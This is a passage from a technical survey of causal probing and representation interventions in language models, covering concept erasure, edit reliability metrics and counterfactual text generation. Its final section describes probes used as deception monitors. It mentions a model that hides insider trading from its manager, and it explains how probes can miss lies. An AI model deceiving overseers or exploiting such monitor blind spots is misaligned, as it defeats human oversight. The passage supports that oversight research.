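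A language model stores a vector u for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(h · u), where h is the model's representation of the context. Suppose that u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar differences point in the same direction, γ. Then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are a positive multiple of h · γ, so γ works as a linear probe for gender that needs no training on labelled text. If the French text in a training set were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender might learn to detect French. The word pairs avoid this problem because both words in each pair are in the same language.

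Park and colleagues call two properties causally separable if every combination of their values can occur. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, since a word cannot be switched to French and Russian at once.

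Separable properties need not have perpendicular directions, because ordinary angles in a representation space have no fixed meaning. Suppose gender has the direction (1, 0) and French the direction (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. We can replace every word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b) and every representation (x, y) with (x, x + y). All the products h · u stay the same, so the model's predictions do too, but the two directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

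Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a way to measure angles in which separable properties are always perpendicular:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀMγ′ = 0 for causally separable properties.

To estimate M, they assume that knowing one property of a word picked at random from the vocabulary does little to help predict another, separable property. This is more plausible for a list of words than for running text, where the French passages might be mostly about men. The assumption lets them use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors as M. It leaves one free number for each dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principled reason.

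The inner product can also be used to edit a representation. Adding αMγ to h changes the log-odds for another property with direction γ′ in proportion to αγ′ᵀMγ, which is zero if the properties are separable. Adding γ instead could change the other property's log-odds even if the two are separable.

LEACE also uses an inverse covariance matrix, that of the representations, so its result stays essentially the same when the coordinates change. The result of an orthogonal projection can depend on the coordinates. Guerner and colleagues define P as orthogonal, although the projection LEACE finds usually is not. Their recombination works either way, because h_C and h_R add up to h whether or not they are perpendicular.

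Park and colleagues tested 27 properties in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the word pairs pointed in a common direction more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish distinguished Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the direction for gender did not. When they edited the model's representation of "Long live the" for gender, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest edit strength "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

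Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related properties, such as verb properties, formed groups with larger inner products. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a small inner product is weak evidence that two properties are separable. The groups of related properties and the precise effects of the edits are better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

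The method also covers fewer properties than a probe can. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it requires properties with two values and pairs of single-token words. No such pairs exist for truthfulness. A pair can also reflect several properties, which reintroduces some of the ambiguity the pairs were meant to avoid. The theory covers only the last representation before the output, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most causal probing takes place, to future work.

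### Grammatical number on a single axis

Guerner and colleagues hoped that a better objective might find a one-dimensional subspace with all the information about a property. Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) reports something close to this for verb number in six models, including GPT-2 large, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. His method looks for directions along which representations vary a lot and that strongly affect the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", without training a probe for number. In late layers of each model, one direction stood out.

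He scored each model by how often it favoured plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. Keeping only this direction gave a score of at least 0.91 in every model, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When he applied the edit throughout a longer text, models also made errors with verbs he had not used to find the direction, such as "has" and "have".

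Removing the direction brought the score down to 0.25 or less. If the remainder contained no information about number, the score should have been about 0.5. A score well below that means the remainder still distinguishes singular from plural subjects, but leads the model to favor the wrong verb form. So the direction is enough to control agreement, but removing it doesn't fully erase number.

Other tasks need larger subspaces. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to work out which name appears only once. The smallest subspaces that were necessary and sufficient for this had 16 to 143 dimensions in total across two positions in the sentence.

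### What linear erasure leaves behind

Like INLP, LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. Suppose the singular nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the plural nouns are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every singular noun and −1 for every plural one.

This happens often in practice. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) used LEACE to erase gender, safety and sycophancy from the middle layers of 13 language models, for 39 cases in total. A small neural network trained on the edited representations still predicted the erased property, on average, 18 to 19 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common value. The results differed greatly between properties. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, while gender, which is strongly correlated with profession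 in these data, was the hardest to remove.

The result makes nonlinear encoding a plausible explanation for some of the low scores in Guerner and colleagues' experiments. The evidence is indirect, because Avitan and colleagues used different properties and layers, and the models may not use the information the classifier recovered.

No known method hides a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, and the LEACE team suspects that none can unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could encode the property like an encrypted message. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that its method hid properties better when it kept fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure meant discarding more of the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a nonlinear method with theoretical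 guarantees, but these depend on conditions about the whole population of representations, which a finite sample can only approximate.

### Representations the model never produces

Another problem with recombination is that it creates representations the model never produced. In the example with "goes" and "walk", these make up 42 per cent of the recombined representations and encode "go" or "walks". The counterfactual measure depends on how the model responds to them, but training never required the model to respond sensibly to them.

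Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such departures from the natural range are almost unavoidable. Suppose all natural representations of a class lie within a circle of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the right edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of the point at the top, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

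They also measured the problem in three common kinds of intervention, including adding the difference between two class averages. All three produced representations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. Interventions that exaggerate a feature may move representations even further away. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, and AlterRep moved components to four times their original distance from the boundary.

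Leaving the natural range is harmless if later computations ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural representations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four, so it doesn't affect the network's normal decisions. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first representation of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now outputs "A", as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts, which tests on a few prompts may miss.

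The recombination in Guerner and colleagues' method is less prone to this failure. They edit the last hidden state, h, which the model then only has to multiply by each word's vector. Each component therefore contributes separately to a word's score, and no later unit can respond to an unusual combination. The risk is greater in earlier layers, where researchers used INLP and AlterRep to study BERT.

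One remedy is to penalise unnatural representations while searching for the subspace. Grant and colleagues did this with distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap between two inputs so that the model's output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They penalised the distance between each edited representation and the average of natural ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited representations closer to the natural range without making the interventions less accurate. In an artificial task, the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes left out of the search. However, this closeness does not rule out hidden pathways, and the team has no general test for harmful departures from the natural range.

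Avitan and colleagues use a similar idea for erasure. Their method trains a nonlinear probe and follows its gradient, as Tucker and colleagues did, but restricts each step to directions in which nearby natural representations vary, and limits its length to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. The best version first applies LEACE and another linear step. It reduced the probe's advantage over guessing to between 0 and 1.6 points, depending on how much damage to other properties they allowed. A version that took steps of similar size without restricting their direction left an advantage of 6 to 10 points, and in many cases it exceeded the permitted damage at every step.

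This comparison supports keeping edited representations close to natural ones, but the team measured damage only to properties it had chosen in advance, such as profession when erasing gender. It also made all these measurements with probes rather than by putting the edited representations back into the language models, so the results do not show how the edits would change what the models write.

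## 2023–2025: Measuring what a model uses and whether interventions are precise

From 2023, researchers began to score how far models rely on the right properties, and then to check the edits on which those scores depend. For example, a model might complete "the boy with the key" with "locks", then switch to "lock" after an edit meant to make only "key" plural. The model may be wrongly relying on the nearer noun, or the edit may also have made "boy" plural, in which case the model responded correctly.

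### Comparing a model with the causes of its task

Davies and colleagues, who divided properties into causal and environmental ones, built a method that uses this distinction to score models, called competence-based analysis of language models (CALM). Linguists distinguish performance, how people use language in practice, from competence, the knowledge behind it. Accuracy measures a model's performance, but a model can be accurate by relying either on a task's causal properties or on clues that usually accompany them.

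CALM compares the model with the task's causal graph. For verb agreement, the graph has an arrow from the subject's number to the verb but none from the number of a noun closer to the verb. Changing the subject's number in the model's representation should therefore change the verb, while changing the closer noun's number should not. The second requirement resembles counterfactual invariance, except that the change is inside the model rather than in the text.

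The competence score is an average over inputs x and settings z of the properties:

competence = E[S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))].

M(x | do(z)) is the model's prediction after the intervention, G(x | do(z)) is the prediction that the causal graph implies, and S measures their similarity from 0 to 1.

### Edits of limited size

To change a property, Davies and colleagues follow a probe's gradient, as Tucker and colleagues had done. Tucker's team kept going until the probe's error stopped falling, however far the representation had moved by then. In CALM's gradient-based interventions, no number in the representation may move by more than a limit ε. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

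h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕ L(probe(h), desired answer)).

Each number in h goes up or down by ε, whichever reduces the probe's error. A second version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 40 smaller steps and pulls back any number that has moved beyond the limit.

Limiting how far each number can move still allows an edit to change all of them. Suppose a probe computes the log-odds that a noun is plural as 2a + 0.1b, where a and b are the two numbers in the noun's representation. For a noun at (1, 3), the result is 2.3. With ε = 1.5, FGSM moves the noun to (−0.5, 1.5), where the result is −0.85 and the probe classifies it as singular. The second number moves as far as the first, although the probe hardly depends on it. In BERT, shifting each of 768 numbers by 0.1 moves the representation a distance of about 2.8.

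Computer scientists first used these methods to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture, so such an edit might change the probe's prediction without changing what the representation encodes. An experiment from 2018 suggests that it can change both. Kos, Fischer and Song attacked a probe on an image model's internal representations, and the pictures that the model then generated resembled the class they had targeted. In CALM, the rest of the language model takes the place of the part that generates the picture.

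Gradient-based interventions work with any differentiable probe, so researchers can compare edits based on linear and nonlinear probes. However, they do not guarantee that an edit avoids damage to unrelated information. INLP, by contrast, keeps the distances between representations as close as possible to the original ones while it removes linear information.

### Fourteen relations between words

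Davies and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 collections of sentences with a missing word. Each collection covers one relation between words, such as "is a kind of", "is part of" or "is used for". For example, the missing word in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" is "device", because a laser is a kind of device. For each collection, its own relation is the causal property and the other 13 are environmental.

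For each relation, they trained a small neural network as a probe to distinguish correct words from words that belonged to other sentences in the same collection. The probe's inputs were the vector at the gap and the vector of a candidate word. The intervention then changed the vector at the gap so that the probe would classify the relation as absent. They intervened in the last layer, where the model computes its prediction from that one vector, so no later layer could undo the change.

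They scored each intervention by comparing the model's most likely words before and after it. The score is the share of words that stay for the 13 environmental relations, and the share that disappear for the causal relation. For example, if the two most likely words are "device" and "tool" and an edit to the part-of relation leaves "device" but replaces "tool", that edit scores one half. The competence score is the average over all 14 relations, and they also averaged over lists of one to ten words.

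BERT's average competence was 0.381 and RoBERTa's was 0.334, although their accuracy was almost identical (0.3099 and 0.3094). A model whose predictions all changed after every intervention would score 1/14, or 0.071, because it would get only the causal relation right. Both models scored higher than this on every task, and Davies and colleagues conclude that both are much more competent than a model that does not distinguish causal from environmental properties.

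Another possible baseline is a model whose predictions never change. It would get all 13 environmental relations right and score 13/14, or 0.93, without using the causal relation. The score therefore depends mainly on how stable the predictions are. For BERT to average 0.381, the environmental interventions must have replaced between 59 and 67 per cent of its most likely words, depending on how many the causal interventions replaced. For RoBERTa the range is 64 to 72 per cent. The combined score does not show whether the causal relation had a larger effect than the others, which is what competence should mean here.

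The score also depends on ε, the limit on the size of the edits. The researchers set it to 0.1 because smaller edits changed the predictions for only a few sentences, while even random changes of 0.3 did considerable damage. A smaller limit would have left more predictions unchanged and moved both models' scores towards 0.93. If RoBERTa's vectors are on a different scale from BERT's, edits of the same size may disturb one model more than the other, which could explain some of the gap between their scores.

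Davies and colleagues also tested whether differences in competence between the two models were related to differences in their accuracy. Across the 14 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.508 (p = 0.064). With so few tasks, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.8, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one. The tasks are also not independent, because the same 14 probes contribute to every score. The result justifies a larger study, but it does not establish that competence predicts accuracy.

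The relations also overlap. Knowing that a tree has leaves helps a person infer what kind of thing it is, so an edit to one relation may legitimately change answers about another. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 13 varied relations can together stand in for spurious associations. They also suggest that partial competence may explain why BERT's answers about categories can change when a prompt switches from singular to plural, but they did not test this on such prompts.

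### Completeness and selectivity

CALM works only if each edit changes one relation and leaves the other 13 alone. Canby and colleagues, a team that includes Davies, set out to measure how well edits meet this condition, and published the final version of their study in December 2025. They were responding to criticism such as the proof by Kumar and colleagues that a probe may use features unrelated to its property. Such a proof does not give the size of the damage in a real model, so they define three quantities to measure it:

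- **Completeness** is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets.
- **Selectivity** is how little it changes other properties.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), where C is completeness and S is selectivity.

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0. Its reliability is therefore 0, although an ordinary average would be 0.5. An edit that replaces the whole representation with that of another sentence might be complete, but it would also score badly because it would not be selective.

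Nobody can directly observe what a representation encodes, so Canby and colleagues judge the edits with a second set of probes, called validation probes. Ideally, a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 1 after a counterfactual intervention meant to make a subject plural, and gives singular and plural equal probability after an intervention meant to remove number. They measure selectivity by how much the edit changes the output of a validation probe for another property.

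They used sentences like the one about the boy with the keys. The subject's number is the causal property, and the nearer noun's number is the environmental one. The validation probes learned from sentences in which the two numbers are independent, so a probe for one gains nothing on average by detecting the other. The probes identified the subject's number with 97.3 per cent accuracy and the nearer noun's with 94.4 per cent.

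In the full test set of 305,000 sentences, only about one in six has a noun in a phrase between the subject and the verb. In these sentences, the noun nearer the verb is singular after roughly 86 per cent of singular subjects and 71 per cent of plural ones. The natural correlation between the grammatical number of the subject and that of the nearer noun is therefore much weaker than the correlations with which Kumar and colleagues caused the most damage. A method that does well on this test set might still fail when two properties nearly always occur together.

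### Erasure as a game between two opponents

The comparison covers INLP, AlterRep, three gradient-based methods and RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, the subject of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). INLP removes whichever direction its current probe happens to use. RLACE instead looks for the projection that does the most harm to the best possible linear classifier:

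min over w, max over P, of Σ L(w · Ph, C).

Here P is a projection that removes a chosen number of directions, w is the classifier's direction, C is the property and L is the classifier's error on one example. Training alternates between several steps that update the classifier to reduce its error and several steps that update the projection to increase it.

In the earlier example with four nouns, INLP first removed the direction (1, 0), and a new probe could still classify three of them. The optimal projection in the game removes the direction (1, 1), as mean projection does, and after this single step no classifier can recover number.

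RLACE is "relaxed" in that it searches among averages of projections as well as projections themselves, as *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains. Gradual improvement is hard if only projections are allowed, because the points between them may not be projections. For example, averaging a projection that keeps only the first number with one that keeps only the second gives a matrix that halves both. This matrix is not a projection, because applying it twice gives quarters. At the end of the search, RLACE converts the result into a true projection.

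### Results in BERT's last layer

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, each at the setting that gave the method its highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
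| PGD | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AutoAttack combines several gradient attacks. AlterRep did best with α = 0.1, a much weaker intervention than the α = 4 that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to study relative clauses. The two removal methods disturbed the encoding of the nearer noun's number least, but they rarely brought the validation probe's predictions close to an even split.

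The low selectivity of the gradient methods casts doubt on CALM's results. FGSM was most reliable at ε = 0.112, close to the 0.1 that Davies and colleagues had used with the same method, model and layer. If edits of that size change the number of the wrong noun, they may well change the wrong relation between words too. That could explain why the environmental interventions replaced more than half of BERT's predictions. The two studies used different probes and properties, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

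The scores partly support Kumar and colleagues' criticism. With every method, stronger edits tend to be more complete but less selective, and even the most selective edits changed the validation probe's predictions about the other noun. But AlterRep, which gets its directions from INLP's probes, still reached 0.83. So a probe with an impure direction can be good enough for one kind of edit and poor for another.

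### A noun without a number

Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP and RLACE were selective but incomplete because their designers optimised them to minimise unrelated damage. They also note that linear methods may miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. The goal of removal may also be a problem, because every noun BERT saw in training was singular or plural. Its training therefore didn't determine how to represent a noun without number or what to predict from it. A counterfactual edit that makes a singular noun plural has a more realistic goal, because BERT has represented many plural nouns.

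The same argument casts doubt on the measurement, because the validation probes were not trained on erased representations either. Suppose a method erases number so thoroughly that every noun ends up with the same representation. A validation probe then gives the same output for every noun, but that output might be "90 per cent singular". The method would get a low completeness score even though no trace of the original number remained.

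Canby and colleagues defend the even split by distinguishing two uses of removal. Someone protecting a private attribute has to assume that others will train new classifiers on the erased representations, so removal succeeds if no new classifier beats a constant prediction, such as a 70 per cent probability of singular when 70 per cent of subjects are singular. In causal probing, the language model is not retrained after the edit. An ideal removal should therefore make it favour neither singular nor plural, and a probe that has not been retrained either is the closer analogy. This justifies the goal, but it does not guarantee that a probe's predictions on unfamiliar representations match the model's.

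### Other models and other layers

BERT turned out to be unusual among the models in the final version of the study, which also covers GPT-2 and three Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. To save computing time, the team tried only three of the methods on the two larger models. These are the highest reliability scores in the last layer of each model.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
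|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

In the models other than BERT, the gradient methods did much better than the others. INLP was also more reliable than AlterRep in all three Pythia models, which is unexpected given the argument about nouns without a number. An earlier version of the study had the phrase "the plight of nullifying interventions", meaning removal, in its title. The emphasis in the final abstract is instead that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones, which fits this table better.

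The ranking also reverses within BERT. AlterRep is the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12, while the gradient methods do better in the first nine layers, as they do in every layer of the other four models. Comparing methods only in BERT's last layer would therefore lead to the wrong choice for most of the network.

One possible reason is that models encode number nonlinearly in their middle layers and make it linear near the output, because the last step of the computation is linear. In the smallest Pythia model, the linear methods were much more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. GPT-2's results don't fit this explanation, because INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in its last layer. Still, the difference between layers is a reason for caution about the linear subspaces in the previous section, since Guerner et al. and Park et al. both worked with the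 final representation.

### When probes judge probes

One can object that these scores use probes to assess methods that critics distrust because they use probes. Training on balanced data removes one source of error but leaves others. Kumar and colleagues' argument implies that a validation probe may still respond partly to the wrong noun, even though this does not make it more accurate. The validation probe may also share a weakness with the probe that guided the edit. The gradient methods and the main validation probes both use small neural networks, so an edit that causes errors in one might also cause errors in the other.

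Canby and colleagues checked for such a bias by repeating the comparison with linear validation probes. The order of the methods hardly changed, but their scores did. With linear probes, INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, and AlterRep also scored lower on selectivity. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

BERT's own predictions are better evidence than the validation probes. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers made strong counterfactual edits to the vectors and passed them to BERT's last step, it chose the wrong form nearly every time. If the edits had only destroyed information, BERT would have been guessing and would have been right about half the time. The edits must therefore have encoded the opposite grammatical number in a form that BERT uses.

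This supports the scores for completeness, but there is no equivalent check on selectivity. BERT should ignore the nearer noun when it chooses a verb, so its choice can't be used to check whether an edit changed that noun. The settings with the strongest effect on the verb were not always the most reliable. With the gradient methods in Pythia, the effect kept growing after selectivity had begun to fall, so a researcher who chose the setting with the biggest effect would have accepted more unrelated damage than necessary.

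All these results concern one grammatical task with two properties, each with two values. Most questions about language models involve more properties. An edit that leaves information about the nearer noun intact might still damage information about tense, topic or style without changing the selectivity score.

### Swapping a feature between two inputs

Another way to check an edit is to prompt the model directly about the other properties. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The attributes of Paris, for example, are its continent, country, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

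To change the continent, they run a language model on one prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo. They then replace one part of the representation of "Paris" with the same part of the representation of "Tokyo". If the columns of V span the subspace that a method has identified as "continent", the new representation is

h′ = h(Paris) − VVᵀh(Paris) + VVᵀh(Tokyo).

The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of successful changes, the Iso score is the share of other attributes that keep their value, and the final score is their average.

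The result is measured from the model's own answers, so it doesn't depend on the reliability of a validation probe. The replacement part also comes from a real input, whereas CALM and the methods that Canby and colleagues compared can create representations that no sentence would produce. Even so, the new part and the old remainder may form a combination that the model has never produced, the problem Grant and colleagues analysed.

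Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Some of the results, in per cent, are below. The first column shows scores for entities that the method had not seen in training, and the second for new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe, based on RLACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
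| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Distributed alignment search, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to express a representation as a small number of active features from a long list. Grant and colleagues later added a penalty for unnatural representations to distributed alignment search. The multi-task version of that method used here instead penalises changes to other attributes. It trains on both requirements that the benchmark tests, so some advantage was to be expected.

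The benchmark takes an ordinary average of the Iso and Cause scores, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50, because its Iso score would be nearly 100 per cent and its Cause score nearly zero. The adversarial probe scores no better than this, although it does change some attributes, and even the best method scores only 10 to 16 points higher. With a harmonic mean, which reliability uses, an edit that did nothing would score close to zero.

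Part of the difficulty may come from the model rather than the methods. If the model stores some facts together, no edit could change one without changing the other. All five methods that trained with labels had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, but they separated language from continent more easily. The multi-task method also worked better in later layers. When it targeted the country, the share of other attributes that stayed the same rose from about 50 per cent at layer 8 to 80 per cent at layer 16.

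Some attributes also follow from others. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but the benchmark counts it as an error if changing the country also changes the continent. A model could get a perfect score only by giving contradictory answers. This is less of a problem in grammar, since a singular subject can appear next to a plural noun.

### Rerunning the same text

Canby's and Huang's teams both check a short list of properties that they chose beforehand. A broader test is to see whether an edit changes unrelated text. This is difficult because a language model usually chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so text generated after an edit will differ from the old text even if the edit did nothing.

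Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solve this by holding the randomness fixed. For each possible next token w, a model computes a score ℓ(w), called a logit. One way to draw a token with the right probability is to add a separate random number to every logit and pick the token with the highest total:

next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + U(w).

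If the numbers U(w) are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this procedure reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also turns the language model into a structural causal model, in which the text so far determines the logits and all the randomness comes from the noise U. Researchers can then compute a counterfactual in the usual way, by inferring the noise, changing the model and running it again with the same noise.

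Many values of the noise would have produced the same text, so the method draws one set at random from those that would have. At each position, it first draws the total of logit and noise for the token that appeared, then draws lower totals for the other tokens. Subtracting the logits from these totals gives the noise.

For example, suppose the logits are 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", and the noise is −0.5 and 1. The totals are 1.5 and 1, so the text contains "Paris". If an edit changes both logits to 1, the totals become 0.5 and 2, and the counterfactual text contains "Rome". With noise of 1 and 0.3 instead, the word is "Paris" both before and after the edit.

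With this procedure, an unedited model reproduces the original text exactly. Where the edited model's text first differs from the original, the edit must have raised the new token's logit relative to the old one's, because the noise and the preceding words are the same. Later differences are harder to interpret because the changed word alters the context for everything after it.

The team tested several common interventions on GPT-2 XL and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They started 500 texts with the first five words of sentences from Wikipedia, let the original model write up to 25 more tokens, and reran each text through the edited model. The texts' topics were mostly unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged.

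The most precise method, MEMIT, changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one fact. The researchers used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and, in another test, the natural habitat of koalas to New Zealand. Unrelated sentences still changed by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by edit distance. Steering the model's representations towards honesty or one gender changed the text more, as did training the model to follow instructions. For instance, the original Llama 3 model continued "It was also included on" with a limited-edition vinyl single, while the version trained to follow instructions continued it with a live album.

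Edit distance can exaggerate how widely an edit acts, because one changed word near the start can alter the rest of a text. But a user would read the whole text, so the distance fairly measures what the edit does in practice. It also detects changes to individual texts that would cancel out in a comparison of averages.

The researchers also tested sentences that the edit should affect, using 75 texts in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. These figures understate how often the edited model would name Rome in a new text, because the counterfactuals reuse noise from texts in which the original model chose "Paris", and that noise tends to favour "Paris". In the two-city example, the edited model would choose Rome in half of new texts, but in only 43 per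 cent of the texts that originally contained "Paris".

Other details changed along with the city. In one text, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and in the counterfactual version, in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as side effects of the edit or as spurious associations between places and other words. But one would also expect a museum in Rome to have a different founder. As with a city's country and continent, someone has to decide which facts should stay fixed before the change counts as an error.

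The counterfactual texts depend on an assumption about how the model draws tokens, which no data from the model can confirm. If the model picks the token with the highest sum of a logit and independent noise, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution to match the model's probabilities. But other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities. With separate noise for the original and the edited model, for example, each text would be as likely as before, yet the edited model would name Rome in 50 per cent of the texts in the two-city example instead of 43. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by its simplicity and its long use in research on how people make decisions. A developer who generates text by adding Gumbel noise could make the assumption true and save the noise instead of having to infer it.

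## 2025–2026: Counterfactual tests of probes for truth and deception

Developers want to use probes to detect false or deceptive output while a language model is running. A deceptive model may write text that looks honest, so reading the text may not be enough. A linear probe on one layer takes almost no compute to run, and developers increasingly use such probes as monitors, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). But a probe may have learned to detect a feature that merely tends to accompany lies. It will then miss lies without that feature and flag honest answers that have it.

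### Truth and negation

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to distinguish true from false statements by a language model's representations of them. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is not in India". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure by approximating the representation of a statement as

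h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average representation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but the order reverses for negated statements.

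Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1):

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A maximum-margin probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 1). It gives every negated statement a score of zero, so it cannot separate the true ones from the false ones. If t_P were twice as long, the probe would get every negated statement wrong. The second coordinate is a spurious feature that always matches the truth in affirmative statements. Adding negated statements to the training data breaks this correlation, and the best probe then uses only the first coordinate.

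Bürger and colleagues tested a detector based on t_G on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. On topics left out of training, it was 93.9 per cent accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. It did better than logistic regression (95 against 79 per cent) on 104 replies from role-play scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie. However, after the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The researchers suggest that each topic has further features that correlate with truth only within that topic.

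### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of conversations. The user asks the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a dishonest person in the other. Both continue with the same true fact, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal, so the replies contain no lies and the probe learns only from the effect of the instruction.

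The researchers then tested the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model trades shares on inside information and reports to its manager, sometimes hiding what it knew. They measured how well the probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive replies score 5 and 2 and two honest ones score 3 and 1, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means the honest reply scores higher in every pair.

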